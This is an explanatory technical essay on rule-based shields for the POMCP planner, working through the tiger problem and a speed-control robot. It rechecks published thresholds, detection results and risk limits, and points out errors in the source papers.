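# Rule-based shields for autonomous planners: how readable rules make behaviour checkable, and what they do not guarantee

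## Planners that act on beliefs, and shields that block actions

An autonomous planner is a program that repeatedly chooses its next action by working out the likely consequences of each available action. Planners control mobile robots and other machines, and they can seldom observe the full state of the world. A robot entering a warehouse aisle, for example, may have only a noisy sensor to detect whether boxes are blocking the far end. Such a planner acts on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world. A rule-based shield is a short list of human-readable conditions on that belief, and it blocks any action whose condition isn't met. One such rule is "Drive fast only if the probability that the aisle is clear is at least 90%."

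The central work on such shields comes from Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli at the University of Verona. In *Active Generation of Logical Rules for POMCP Shielding* (2022), they wrote that their shields have "useful implications on the security and trustworthiness of the algorithm". Judging that claim requires knowing how the planner reaches a decision and how a shield affects it.

### Deciding when the state is hidden

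The standard mathematical model of the situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, helped bring it from operations research into artificial intelligence. A POMDP consists of:

- a set S of states, one of which is the true one at any moment, although the planner cannot observe it directly;
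- a set A of actions;
- a set O of observations, the signals that reach the planner after it acts;
- a transition model T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′;
- an observation model Z(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o once action a has led to s′;
- a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, negative where the action does harm.

A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, and the planner's aim is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that bears on the future. Since the planner cannot observe that state, it works with the belief B, where B(s) is the probability of state s given all the actions and observations so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' theorem turns the old belief into a new one:

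B′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) B(s) / P(o | B, a)

The sum gives the probability that the action has led to each state s′. Multiplying by Z then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely. Dividing by the total of the numerator over all states s′ makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the warehouse aisle is either clear or cluttered and stays that way, and the robot initially considers both equally likely. Its sensor reports "no obstacle" 70% of the time in a clear aisle and 20% of the time in a cluttered one. One "no obstacle" report raises the probability that the aisle is clear from 0.50 to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.10), or 0.78. A second raises it to 0.92. Under the 90% rule, the robot may drive fast only after the second report.

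A policy is a function from beliefs to actions. *Rule-Based Policy Interpretation and Shielding for Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, 2022) notes that finding the best policy exactly is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is limited (in practice, too hard for large problems) and undecidable when it is unlimited. Practical planners therefore approximate the best policy, and many do so online, computing each decision only when it is needed.

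### How POMCP chooses an action

*Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced POMCP (Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning), the planner inside the Verona shields. POMCP needs only a simulator, not written-out models T and Z. The simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward, drawn with the right probabilities. Silver and Veness could therefore run POMCP on a partially observable version of PacMan with about 10⁵⁶ states, far too many to sum over in Bayes' theorem.

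POMCP stores its belief as a large set of particles, each a sampled possible state. If the aisle is clear in 920 of 1,000 particles, the planner's estimated probability of a clear aisle is 0.92. After a real action and observation, POMCP picks a particle at random, simulates the same action from that state, and compares the simulated observation with the real one. If they match, it adds the simulated next state to a new set; otherwise, it discards that state. It repeats this until the new set is full. In the complete algorithm, simulations run during the search also supply particles. As the number of particles grows, the set approaches the exact belief. Over a long run, however, too few particles may fit the actions and observations so far. Programmers then add more, for instance by adding noise to the particles that remain.

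To choose an action, POMCP draws a particle, treats it as the true state and simulates a future from it, alternating actions and observations until discounting makes further rewards negligible. It repeats this as often as time allows; Silver and Veness could run hundreds of thousands of simulations per second. The results go into a search tree. Each node stands for a history h, a sequence of actions and observations, and holds two numbers: N(h), the count of simulations that have passed through it, and V(h), their average return. Once a simulation leaves the tree, POMCP picks the remaining actions by some simple policy, such as at random, and adds one node for the first new history it met. Inside the tree it picks the action a with the largest value of

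V(ha) + c · √(log N(h) / N(ha))

where ha is the history h followed by a. The average V(ha) favours actions that have done well, and the square root is a bonus for actions that the search has seldom tried. The constant c sets the weight of the bonus.

A small example shows how much the choice of action depends on c. Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a node, of which 90 tried action A, with an average return of 10, and 10 tried action B, with an average of 6. The square roots are 0.23 for A and 0.68 for B. With c = 5, A leads by 11.1 to 9.4, so the search tries A again. With c = 10, B leads by 12.8 to 12.3, so the search tries B. If c is too small, the search can neglect a good action after a few unlucky simulations, while a value that is too large makes it spend its time on poor ones. The right value depends on the scale of the rewards, and engineers have to tune it by hand for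 each problem. A wrong value causes only occasional bad decisions, which, as Mazzi points out, makes the fault realistic and hard to spot. The Verona group deliberately introduced this fault in many of their tests.

When its search time runs out, POMCP takes the action with the highest average return, ignoring the exploration bonus. After receiving the real observation, it makes the node for that action and observation the root of a new tree, uses the node's particles as the new belief, and discards the rest of the old tree.

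Silver and Veness proved that for problems with a finite horizon, the values in the tree converge to the optimal ones as simulations accumulate, given a correct belief and a suitable c. A working robot cannot be sure of either condition, and it can run only a limited number of simulations. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli observed in *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021) that POMCP generally performs very well with many particles but sometimes misjudges the risk of an action, especially when time or computing power limits the number of particles.

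### Why nobody can read the policy in advance

An engineer inspecting a planner before deployment would like a table or formula that gives the action for each belief, but POMCP provides neither. It computes an action only for a belief it has reached, and there are infinitely many it might reach. Even in the two-state aisle, every number from 0 to 1 is a possible belief. Recording the planner's runs (a run is one complete execution of the task, from start to end) shows its behaviour only for the beliefs reached in those runs.

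POMCP's decisions are also hard to explain. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2023), in *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies*, identify this as a separate difficulty, because each choice is based on a tree of averages over random simulations. An engineer can see from the tree that "fast" scored higher than "slow" on one occasion, but not the probability of clutter at which the order would have flipped. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, also object that POMCP maximises expected return, which does not guarantee that the resulting policy is safe. Their remedy is a shield backed by a proof.

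The Verona group recovers the missing threshold from a trace, which records the beliefs the planner held and the actions it took. An expert writes a rule template, such as "drive fast if the probability of a clear aisle is at least x", and a solver uses the trace to find x. The completed rule can then serve as a shield.

### Where shields come from

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues first proposed shields in *Shield Synthesis* (2015), for circuit designs too complex for anyone to prove that they always keep their critical properties. A shield is a small component added to the design that watches its inputs and outputs and corrects any output that would violate one of those properties.

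Bloem and colleagues give the example of a traffic-light controller where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller may use car sensors, pedestrian buttons, the time of day and even the weather, which can make it too complex to verify formally. But two of its important properties are simple. The two roads must never both have green, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A shield can enforce these with two lines of logic. The highway gets green if the controller requests it and no emergency vehicle is coming. The farm road gets green if the controller requests it, no emergency vehicle is coming, and the controller has not also requested green for the highway. A further property, that both roads must have red before the lights switch, requires some memory of the previous step. Bloem and colleagues required any shield to have correctness, meaning that the combined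 system always satisfies the properties, and minimum interference, meaning that the shield changes the design's output only when necessary and as little as possible. They also suggested that an inspector could certify the small shield instead of the complex design, which is much like the hope behind readable rules.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds at 2 litres per second, with nothing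 flowing out, add 6 litres, so a tank at 93 litres reaches at most 99. Opening the valve at 94 litres is already unsafe, although the tank is not yet full. Alshiekh and colleagues find such limits by treating the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves that a model of the tank allows. The shield permits only those actions after which the controller can still avoid every unsafe state.

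They also distinguished two kinds of shield. A preemptive shield gives the program a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the action the program has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe, as the traffic-light shield does. Post-posed shielding works even on a finished policy that nobody can change. However, the learner may keep choosing unsafe actions indefinitely, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

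The Verona shields are preemptive. They remove the actions whose rules fail for the current belief before POMCP searches among the rest. If no actions remain, POMCP takes a default safe action chosen beforehand. The shield filters only the first action of each simulated future because, as Mazzi explains, the simulation after that point uses a single particle as the true state, so there is no belief to test a rule against. POMCP can therefore rate an action highly because of later actions that the shield will block when POMCP tries to take them.

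*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on shielding in small grid worlds, describes a tool that generates the model of the environment with a single command and computes the shield from it once, before training starts. The user does not have to write or read the model. Any assurance the shield gives comes from the computation, whereas the Verona approach relies on a person reading the rule.

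### The argument, and what a guarantee may cover

The 2022 paper puts its claim about security and trustworthiness in the abstract and does not set out the steps that lead there. Reconstructed, the argument seems to be this:

1. A person can check a readable rule.
2. A shield can enforce a checked rule at run time.
3. Enforcement blocks unexpected actions, meaning actions that violate the rule by more than a set distance.
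4. So the planner is more secure and more trustworthy.

Premise 1 depends on an assumption that Mazzi and colleagues state explicitly, that safety-related properties are simpler to represent than the whole policy. This seems reasonable for a rule about driving fast into clutter. But a rule can be easy to read and still hard to check. For example, "do not open the valve above 93 litres" and "do not open the valve above 95 litres" are equally easy to understand, but you have to work through the flow rates to find that the second lets the tank overflow.

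The conclusion depends on what "secure" means. In their 2021 paper, Mazzi and colleagues called the shield "a security mechanism" that forces POMCP to satisfy high-level requirements. It protects against the planner's own mistakes, not against attackers. The conclusion also holds only if most unexpected actions are bad. Mazzi concedes that POMCP might surprise an expert with a better strategy than the expert's own. He adds that the anomalies in the group's experiments were always bugs, because the tests paired faulty planners with good rules. Those experiments can show that a shield catches planted faults, but they are a poor guide to how often it would block a good action.

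"Guarantee" is ambiguous here too. It may mean that the planner obeys the rule, that the rule describes the planner, or that obeying the rule keeps the world safe.

Compliance with the shield follows almost directly from the design, because POMCP cannot take an action that the shield has removed from the list. However, the Verona shield accepts beliefs that lie outside the rule by less than a set distance, called the tolerance, and the belief it tests is only the particles' approximation.

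How well a rule describes the planner has to be measured. In the 2022 paper, the best rule for when a robot drives fast reached an F1 score of 0.79. This score combines the share of predicted fast moves that were fast with the share of actual fast moves that the rule predicted, and a perfect rule would score 1. The shortfall came from steps where the rule predicted a fast move but the robot went slowly. Mazzi and colleagues also note that a rule can describe the policy only to the extent that the sampled beliefs cover it. A close fit does not show that the shield provides protection, because a shield blocks an action only when the rule and the planner disagree, and a rule that matched its planner perfectly would never block anything.

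Even when a shield has been proved safe, its safety in the real world depends on the model. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, the controller wins by definition whenever the environment does something the model excludes, so the proof does not cover such cases. If a worn valve let in 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow it to open when the tank held 93 litres, and with no outflow the tank would overflow within three seconds. A rule about beliefs depends on the observation model in the same way. In the aisle example, dust on the sensor might make it report "no obstacle" in a cluttered aisle half the time, where the model assumes 20%. After two such reports, the planner's belief in a clear aisle would still be 0.92, and the shield would let the robot drive fast, although the correct probability would be 0.66. The robot would have obeyed the 90% rule, and a person checking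 the rule beforehand would have found nothing wrong with it.

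## The tiger problem: a rule and a shield built from a planner's record

The Verona group's method is easiest to follow on a problem small enough to work through by hand. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger. Opening the treasure door gives a reward of +10, and opening the tiger door gives −100. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which subtracts 1 from its total reward each time. When it listens, the roar seems to come from the tiger's side 85% of the time and from the other side 15% of the time. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra used this "tiger problem" in their 1998 paper on POMDPs, and it remains a standard test for planners.

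The problem is also small enough to compute the optimal policy exactly, which Mazzi and colleagues did with an algorithm called incremental pruning. This let them check whether each of the planner's decisions was right. They had no optimal policy to compare against on their larger problems.

### How sure is sure enough

At the start, each door is equally likely to hide the treasure. Suppose the agent hears a roar from the right, which suggests that the treasure is on the left. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of "treasure left" rises from 0.5 to

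0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85

A second roar from the right raises it to

0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.970

A roar from the left would instead have cancelled the first one and returned the probability to 0.5. Only the difference between the number of roars from the left and from the right matters, so the agent's probability for the favoured door can only be 0.5, 0.85, 0.970, 0.995 and so on.

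Opening a door that hides the treasure with probability p earns 10p − 100(1 − p) on average, or 110p − 100. That is a loss of 45 at p = 0.5, a loss of 6.5 at 0.85 and a gain of about 6.7 at 0.970. The optimal policy is to listen until the agent has heard two more roars from one side than from the other, and then open the door on the other side. A third agreeing roar would make the agent more certain, but not by enough to justify the listening penalty and the delay.

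### The template and its hard requirement

An expert who has not done this arithmetic still knows the general shape of a good policy. The agent should listen while it is unsure and open a door once it is sure enough. Mazzi and colleagues express this as a rule template with four blanks, x₁ to x₄, where p(left) and p(right) are the probabilities that the treasure is behind each door:

- listen if and only if p(right) ≤ x₁ and p(left) ≤ x₂;
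- open the right door if and only if p(right) ≥ x₃;
- open the left door if and only if p(left) ≥ x₄;
- where x₁ = x₂, x₃ = x₄ and x₃ > 0.9.

The last line contains the hard requirements. The two equations make the doors interchangeable, which leaves only two numbers to find, one for listening and one for opening. The inequality is a safety condition that forbids the agent from opening any door with a 10% or greater chance of hiding the tiger. The expert's figure of 0.9 is sensible because, at exactly that probability of the door being safe, opening it loses 1 on average, the same as listening.

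Even a template this short depends on what its symbols mean. In the 2023 journal paper, Mazzi and colleagues define p(left) as the probability that the tiger is on the left, and explain the inequality as "at least 90% sure to find the tiger behind it". Taken literally, the printed rule sends the agent to the tiger. This is clearly a mistake, since the 2021 paper has "treasure" instead of "tiger" and the experiments only make sense with "treasure". Someone who checked the printed rule against its definitions would have rejected a rule that works.

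### How a solver fills in the blanks

To fill in the blanks, Mazzi and colleagues pass the template and a trace of the planner's beliefs and actions to Z3, a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT solver searches for values that make a set of logical formulas containing arithmetic all true. One part of the solver assigns true or false to each inequality without considering the arithmetic. A second part checks whether the assignment is consistent with the rules of arithmetic. If the assignment makes both "x > 0.9" and "x ≤ 0.85" true, the second part rejects it and adds a formula that forbids the combination, and the search continues.

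Real planners seldom follow any short rule all the time, so a solver that had to satisfy every formula would usually find no answer. The group therefore uses MAX-SMT, which distinguishes hard clauses, which must hold, from soft clauses, of which as many as possible should hold. The 2021 algorithm works as follows:

1. Require every blank to lie between 0 and 1, and add the expert's hard requirements.
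2. Take one rule from the template and one step from the trace. Work out the probability of each state from the particles at that step, and put these numbers into the rule. What remains is a condition on the blanks alone.
3. If the planner took the rule's action at that step, keep the condition. If it took another action, negate the condition, because it ought to have been false.
4. Add the soft clause "this condition holds, or the dummy is true". The dummy is a new true-or-false variable that belongs to this clause only. Making it true satisfies the clause whatever the blanks are, at a cost of 1.
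5. Do the same for every rule at every step, then find the values of the blanks that give the lowest total cost.
6. Many values may share that lowest cost. In a second pass, leave the dummies as they are and move the blanks as close as possible to the beliefs in the trace.

(The pseudocode in the 2023 paper has the test in step 3 the wrong way round, though the accompanying text describes it correctly.)

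A made-up trace of four decisions illustrates the two passes. The example uses only the opening rule, which has a single blank, x, and the belief is the probability that the favoured door hides the treasure.

| Decision in the trace | Condition on x |
|---|---|
| Listened at 0.50 | x > 0.50 |
| Listened at 0.85 | x > 0.85 |
| Opened at 0.97 | x ≤ 0.97 |
| Opened at 0.85 (a mistake) | x ≤ 0.85 |

The second and fourth conditions contradict each other, so the solver has to drop one of them. The hard requirement forces x above 0.9, so the solver drops the fourth, for a penalty of 1. Every x above 0.9 and up to 0.97 gives the same penalty. The second pass then selects 0.97, the belief at which the planner opened the door correctly.

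If we removed the hard requirement and added one more mistaken opening at 0.85, any x above 0.85 and up to 0.97 would leave two openings unexplained. An x of 0.85 would leave only the one decision to listen unexplained, so the solver would choose it, and the fitted rule would permit the mistake. The fitted rule can therefore exclude a mistake as long as the planner makes it less often than it does the right thing in the same situation. If the mistake is more common, only the expert's hard requirement keeps it out of the rule.

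Fitting a tiger shield to a trace of 1,000 runs took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop. MAX-SMT is NP-hard, so it can in theory take impractically long, but a template has few blanks and, as Mazzi explains, Z3 can discard many steps whose beliefs are nearly the same.

### A rule fitted to a faulty planner

The group lowered POMCP's exploration constant c to make the planner produce mistakes. The right value for the tiger problem is 110, the difference between the best and worst rewards. In the 2023 paper, Mazzi and colleagues report that POMCP made no errors at this value, but was wrong in about 0.04% of steps at c = 85, 2% at 65 and 24% at 40. Each trace contained 1,000 runs of at most ten steps, and the planner used 32,768 particles.

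From one of the traces at c = 40, the solver produced this rule:

- listen if and only if neither door has a probability above 0.847;
- open a door if and only if its probability is at least 0.966.

Both numbers are close to the beliefs computed earlier, 0.85 after one roar and 0.970 after two that agree. The small differences probably arise because the particles only approximate the exact belief, so the estimates vary slightly from run to run.

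Of the trace's 2,659 steps, 1,058 violated the rule. The rule seems a poor fit even for a planner this bad, but many of the violations were tiny. *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021) gives an example from the same trace, in which the planner listened when one door had a probability of 0.8471, just above the limit of 0.8470 for listening. Listening was the right decision, since the agent had heard only one more roar from one side than from the other. In two other examples, the planner opened a door at 0.860 and at 0.5, and both were real mistakes.

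The solver probably put the listening limit just below 0.85, leaving hundreds of correct decisions on the wrong side of it, because the faulty planner opened a door more often than it listened again after one roar. The planner's average return supports this. In 1,000 runs at c = 40, POMCP earned an average of −4.173 per run. Mazzi and colleagues describe this planner as opening many doors without listening, but a blind opening loses 45 on average. A run seems to end at the first opening, and the detection method described below found 637 wrong openings in the trace. If all of them had been blind, the average return would have been about −27. Most must therefore have come after one roar, when opening a door loses 6.5 on average.

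If so, the mistake was more common than the correct decision in the real trace, as in the second version of the made-up one. The solver would have set the opening threshold near 0.85 as well if the expert had not ruled that out. The group rightly stresses that its method can extract a good rule from a bad trace, but here it could probably do so only because the expert had supplied the 0.9.

The rule permits no action at beliefs from 0.847 to 0.966, the gap between its two thresholds. Mazzi and colleagues attribute the gap to the trace having no beliefs in this range. That is not quite true, since their own examples include beliefs of 0.8471 and 0.860, though the range above 0.860 may well be empty. The gap does little harm in the tiger problem because the agent cannot reach a belief in the middle of it.

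### Measuring how far a decision breaks the rule

To separate real mistakes from near misses, the group measures how far a belief lies from the nearest belief that satisfies the rule. The measure is the Hellinger distance. For two beliefs P and Q over k states, it is

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) · √( Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of state i, and the sum runs over all k states. The distance is 0 when the beliefs are identical and 1 when they have no possible state in common.

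The square roots make a change increase the distance more when one of the probabilities is close to zero. Going from 0.966 to 0.85 gives a distance of 0.15. A change of the same size in the middle of the scale, from 0.616 to 0.5, gives only 0.08. This property suits a problem about risk, since the drop from 0.966 to 0.85 makes the tiger more than four times as likely.

In Mazzi's procedure, the program draws random beliefs and keeps those that satisfy the rule until it has 1,000 representatives. For each step that violates the rule, it computes the distance from the step's belief to the nearest representative. If that distance reaches a set threshold, the program reports the decision as an unexpected action.

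In the trace at c = 40, the distances fell into three groups, near 0, around 0.15 and around 0.4. The formula accounts for all three. Listening at 0.8471 almost satisfies the rule, so its distance is near 0. Opening at 0.85 is 0.15 away from the opening threshold of 0.966, and opening at 0.5 is 0.42 away. With a distance threshold of 0.045, the program flagged 637 of the 1,058 violations. A comparison with the exact policy showed that these were exactly the planner's mistakes. The other 421 violations were correct decisions.

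The argument for shields assumes that unexpected actions are mostly bad, and in this trace all of them were. But the expert's template had the same form as the optimal policy, so the planner had no chance to find a better action that the expert hadn't expected.

The group also compared XPOMCP, its rule-fitting method, with Isolation Forest. This standard anomaly-detection algorithm flags points that are rare and unlike the rest, and it needs no template. The table shows results from the 2023 paper, averaged over many traces. Precision is the share of flagged steps that really were mistakes, and average precision summarises it over all thresholds. The F1 scores measure how well each method finds mistakes at its best threshold. A perfect detector would score 1 on both average precision and F1.

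| c | Steps that were mistakes | Average precision, XPOMCP | Average precision, Isolation Forest | F1, XPOMCP | F1, Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.04% | 0.986 | 0.057 | 0.979 | 0.020 |
| 65 | 2% | 0.999 | 0.539 | 0.999 | 0.771 |
| 40 | 24% | 0.987 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.437 |

Isolation Forest did badly at c = 85 and c = 40. At c = 85, only about one step in 2,500 was a mistake, and false alarms far outnumbered the few mistakes it found. At c = 40, mistakes were no longer rare, making up almost a quarter of all steps. It came closest to XPOMCP at c = 65, where most mistakes followed a single pattern, opening a door immediately without listening. Isolation Forest was much faster, taking under a second per trace against 13 to 15 seconds for XPOMCP, but the difference hardly matters because POMCP needs more than two and a half minutes to produce the trace.

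The comparison favours XPOMCP, which had the expert's template, while Isolation Forest had no equivalent. Mazzi and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to measure how much prior knowledge helps. The F1 scores are also best cases for both methods. They fitted rules on 5 traces, tried 100 thresholds on the other 45 and reported the one that scored highest. Choosing a threshold this way requires already knowing which decisions were wrong. For XPOMCP this probably made little difference at c = 40, because almost any threshold between the group near 0 and the group around 0.15 would have given the same result.

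### From detecting mistakes to blocking them

The shield applies the same test before the planner acts. At each step, it goes through the available actions and puts an action on the list of legal ones if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the shield has no rule for that action;
- the current belief satisfies the action's rule;
- the current belief violates the rule, but lies less than the tolerance away from one of the rule's representatives.

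If the list is empty, the agent takes the default safe action, which in the tiger problem is listening. Otherwise POMCP runs its usual search, except that the first action of each simulated future must come from the list. The shield builds the list once per decision, which did not noticeably affect the running time in the experiments.

The shield experiments used a tolerance of 0.10. Mazzi and colleagues give two reasons for having a tolerance. First, a template is a simplification, so a decision just outside the rule may still be good. If the rule allows high speed below a 5% risk of collision, a risk of 5.2% may be acceptable, but 40% certainly is not. Second, POMCP will reach beliefs that were not in the trace, and a threshold fitted to the trace cannot be exactly right for all of them.

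With the rule fitted at c = 40, the shield treats the three beliefs that matter as follows. The distances in brackets are from each belief to the nearest edge of the rule.

| Probability that the treasure is on the left | Listen | Open left | Open right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | legal | blocked (0.42) | blocked (0.42) |
| 0.85 | legal, within the tolerance (0.003) | blocked (0.15) | blocked |
| 0.970 | blocked (0.16) | legal | blocked |

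In the middle row, the rule strictly forbids listening at 0.85, because its limit is 0.847. The tolerance permits it, and without the tolerance the default action would have the same effect.

### How far the tolerance reaches

The tolerance also weakens the hard requirement. Mazzi and colleagues do not work out by how much, but their formula gives the answer. For an opening threshold of 0.966, a belief p lies exactly 0.10 away when

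√(0.966 p) + √(0.034 (1 − p)) = 1 − 0.10² = 0.99

which gives p ≈ 0.897. The shield would therefore let the agent open a door with a probability just above 0.897, although the expert had demanded more than 0.9. The hard requirement binds the solver when it chooses the threshold. It does not bind the shield, which tests only the finished rule and then adds the tolerance.

Here the excess is harmless, because the agent cannot have a belief near 0.897. The closest possible belief below the threshold is 0.85, at a distance of 0.15, and the shield blocks it. This safety is partly luck. If an engineer had skipped the fitting and used the expert's 0.9 as the opening threshold, with the same tolerance, the shield would accept beliefs down to 0.80. That includes the 0.85 the agent reaches after a single roar, and opening a door at that point was the faulty planner's most common mistake.

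The second pass of the fitting therefore matters a good deal, because it raised the threshold from somewhere above 0.9 to 0.966, next to the beliefs at which the planner opened correctly. This left room for the tolerance. An engineer could avoid depending on that room by testing the hard requirement separately at run time, with no tolerance. A smaller tolerance would also help. At 0.045, the value that worked best for detection at c = 40, the shield would block any opening at a belief below about 0.939.

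### Why the shield worked so well

For each value of c, the group recorded a trace of 1,000 runs without a shield, fitted a shield to it, and then ran the same planner again with the shield in place. These are the results that Mazzi and colleagues published in 2023:

| c | Average return without shield | Average return with shield | Times the shield changed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 3.702 | 3.702 | 0 |
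| 85 | 3.604 | 3.702 | 4 |
| 60 | 3.273 | 3.702 | 113 |
| 40 | −4.173 | 3.702 | 647 |

The shield never intervened when c was correct. When c was wrong, the shield restored the return to exactly that of the correct planner, a statistically significant improvement in all three cases. At c = 40, it changed 647 decisions and turned an average loss of 4.173 into a gain of 3.702. The paper's table labels the third row c = 60, while its text gives 65.

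With the shield, the return is the same to three decimal places in all four rows because the agent has exactly one legal action at every belief it reaches, and that action is always optimal. At 0.50 and 0.85, it may only listen, and at 0.970 it may only open the favoured door. POMCP still runs its search, but with only one action to choose from, even a badly set c doesn't change what the agent does. With the same random seed, all four planners therefore play the same games and earn the same return.

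In effect, the shield has replaced the planner. This was possible because the expert could write a rule for every action, and because two thresholds are enough to describe the optimal policy. Mazzi and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing the correct policy this way is "a goal that is difficult to achieve in real-world problems". An engineer who could write the whole policy as three short rules would not need POMCP anyway. On larger problems, the group writes a rule only for the most critical action, so the shield does not correct any mistakes the planner makes in choosing among the others.

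## The speed-control robot: checking a 5% risk limit by hand

The Verona group's speed-control problem is closer to what a planner might do in a factory. A robot follows a fixed path and has to go as fast as it can without hitting anything. The path has eight segments, each divided into several stretches. There are 35 stretches in all, each 0.6 to 1.4 metres long, and the robot chooses slow, medium or fast for each one.

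Every segment is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed along its whole length, and the robot cannot observe which. Three possibilities for each of eight segments give 6,561 hidden states. In each stretch a sensor reports either "obstacle" or "no obstacle". Mazzi lists the probabilities in his thesis:

| Segment | Sensor reports "obstacle" | Collision at slow speed | Collision at medium speed | Collision at fast speed |
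|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 44% | 0 | 0 | 2.8% |
| Lightly obstructed | 79% | 0 | 5.6% | 11% |
| Heavily obstructed | 86% | 0 | 14% | 25% |

The reward for a stretch is its length multiplied by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the speed, and a collision subtracts 100. The sensor is fairly good at distinguishing a clear segment from an obstructed one, but poor at distinguishing light obstruction from heavy.

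Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the robot's probabilities that the current segment is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. The risk of a collision if it drives fast is then

risk = 0.028·p₀ + 0.11·p₁ + 0.25·p₂

The risk is about 13% when the robot assigns a probability of one third to each of the three possible conditions of the segment, and still 2.8% when it is certain that the segment is clear.

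### A rule with a risk limit

In the tiger problem, the expert's safety condition was a minimum probability for opening a door. In their 2023 paper, Mazzi and colleagues introduced risk-aware rules, in which the expert instead limits the probability of a bad outcome. They argue that this suits safety-critical work better than the usual method of giving collisions a large negative reward, because the link between a reward and the risk the planner takes is "often impossible to evaluate".

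The template for the robot has two blanks, x₁ and x₂:

- drive fast if and only if p₀ ≥ x₁ or p₂ ≤ x₂;
- where risk(x₁, 1 − x₁ − x₂, x₂) < 0.05.

The robot may drive fast if it is confident either that the segment is clear or that it is not heavily obstructed. The last line is a hard requirement. According to Mazzi and colleagues, it "ensures that all the decisions taken by the policy" respect the limit, and the shield checks at run time that the risk is "always below a predefined threshold".

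They then lowered the exploration constant c from its proper value of 103 to 90, recorded 100 runs of the resulting faulty planner and fitted the template to the trace. After 70 seconds the solver returned this rule:

- drive fast if and only if p₀ ≥ 0.910 or p₂ ≤ 0.011.

In the worst case, by their account, the risk under this rule is 0.033, comfortably below 0.05.

### One belief out of many

A reader can check this claim with a pocket calculator. The calculations below are not in the paper, but they use only its rule, its risk formula and the sensor probabilities in the thesis.

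The hard requirement tests a single belief, the one at which both thresholds hold exactly. For the rule above, that belief is p₀ = 0.910, p₁ = 0.079 and p₂ = 0.011, and its risk is

0.028 × 0.910 + 0.11 × 0.079 + 0.25 × 0.011 = 0.037

The published figure is 0.033. The difference probably comes from a slip in the collision table. If the medium-speed figure for a lightly obstructed segment, 0.056, replaces the fast-speed figure, 0.11, the sum is 0.033.

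A bigger problem is that the belief Mazzi and colleagues chose is not the worst case. They describe it that way because p₀ is as low as possible and p₂ as high as possible, which would be right if the rule joined its conditions with "and". The rule uses "or", so a belief has to meet only one of the conditions, and the other probabilities can be anything.

On its own, the condition on p₀ allows a belief of (0.910, 0, 0.090), where all the remaining probability is on heavy obstruction. The risk is 0.048, which is within the limit. The condition on p₂ alone allows a belief of (0, 0.989, 0.011), even though the robot is sure that the segment is obstructed. The risk in that case is 0.112, more than twice the limit.

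The paper lists the fitted rules for four values of c, and the same check works on all of them:

| c | Rule for driving fast | Risk where both thresholds hold, as published | The same, recomputed | Highest risk allowed by the p₀ condition | Highest risk allowed by the p₂ condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | p₀ ≥ 0.911 or p₂ ≤ 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.048 | 0.111 |
| 90 | p₀ ≥ 0.910 or p₂ ≤ 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.048 | 0.112 |
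| 70 | p₀ ≥ 0.898 or p₂ ≤ 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.051 | 0.114 |
| 50 | p₀ ≥ 0.828 or p₂ ≤ 0.070 | 0.046 | 0.052 | 0.066 | 0.120 |

At c = 50, the rule breaks the limit even at the one belief the requirement tests. Using 0.056 instead of 0.11 gives the published figure at c = 50 and c = 70, and comes within 0.001 of it at c = 103. The solver therefore seems to have enforced the requirement correctly, but with a wrong number in it.

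No value of x₂ could have kept the p₂ condition within the 5% limit. Even x₂ = 0 allows the robot to drive fast when it is certain of light obstruction, where the risk is 11%. So the expert's template contradicts the expert's own limit, and the solver could not detect this because the requirement does not cover such beliefs.

### Which beliefs the robot can reach

A dangerous belief matters only if the robot comes to hold it. Suppose the robot enters a segment with all three difficulties equally likely and updates its belief only from its sensor readings. Each "no obstacle" report multiplies the ratio of p₁ to p₂ by 0.21/0.14, or 1.5, and each "obstacle" report multiplies it by 0.79/0.86, or about 0.92. In a lightly obstructed segment, these effects almost cancel. Reaching the belief (0, 0.989, 0.011) requires a ratio of 90, which would take about 250 readings on average, but the robot gets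 only about 35 in a whole run.

Smaller breaches are also impossible at c = 90. Bringing p₂ below 0.011 while the risk stays above 5% takes at least 33 readings in one segment: 13 of "no obstacle" and 20 of "obstacle", which give a risk of 5.1%. But with 35 stretches spread over eight segments, no segment can have more than 28.

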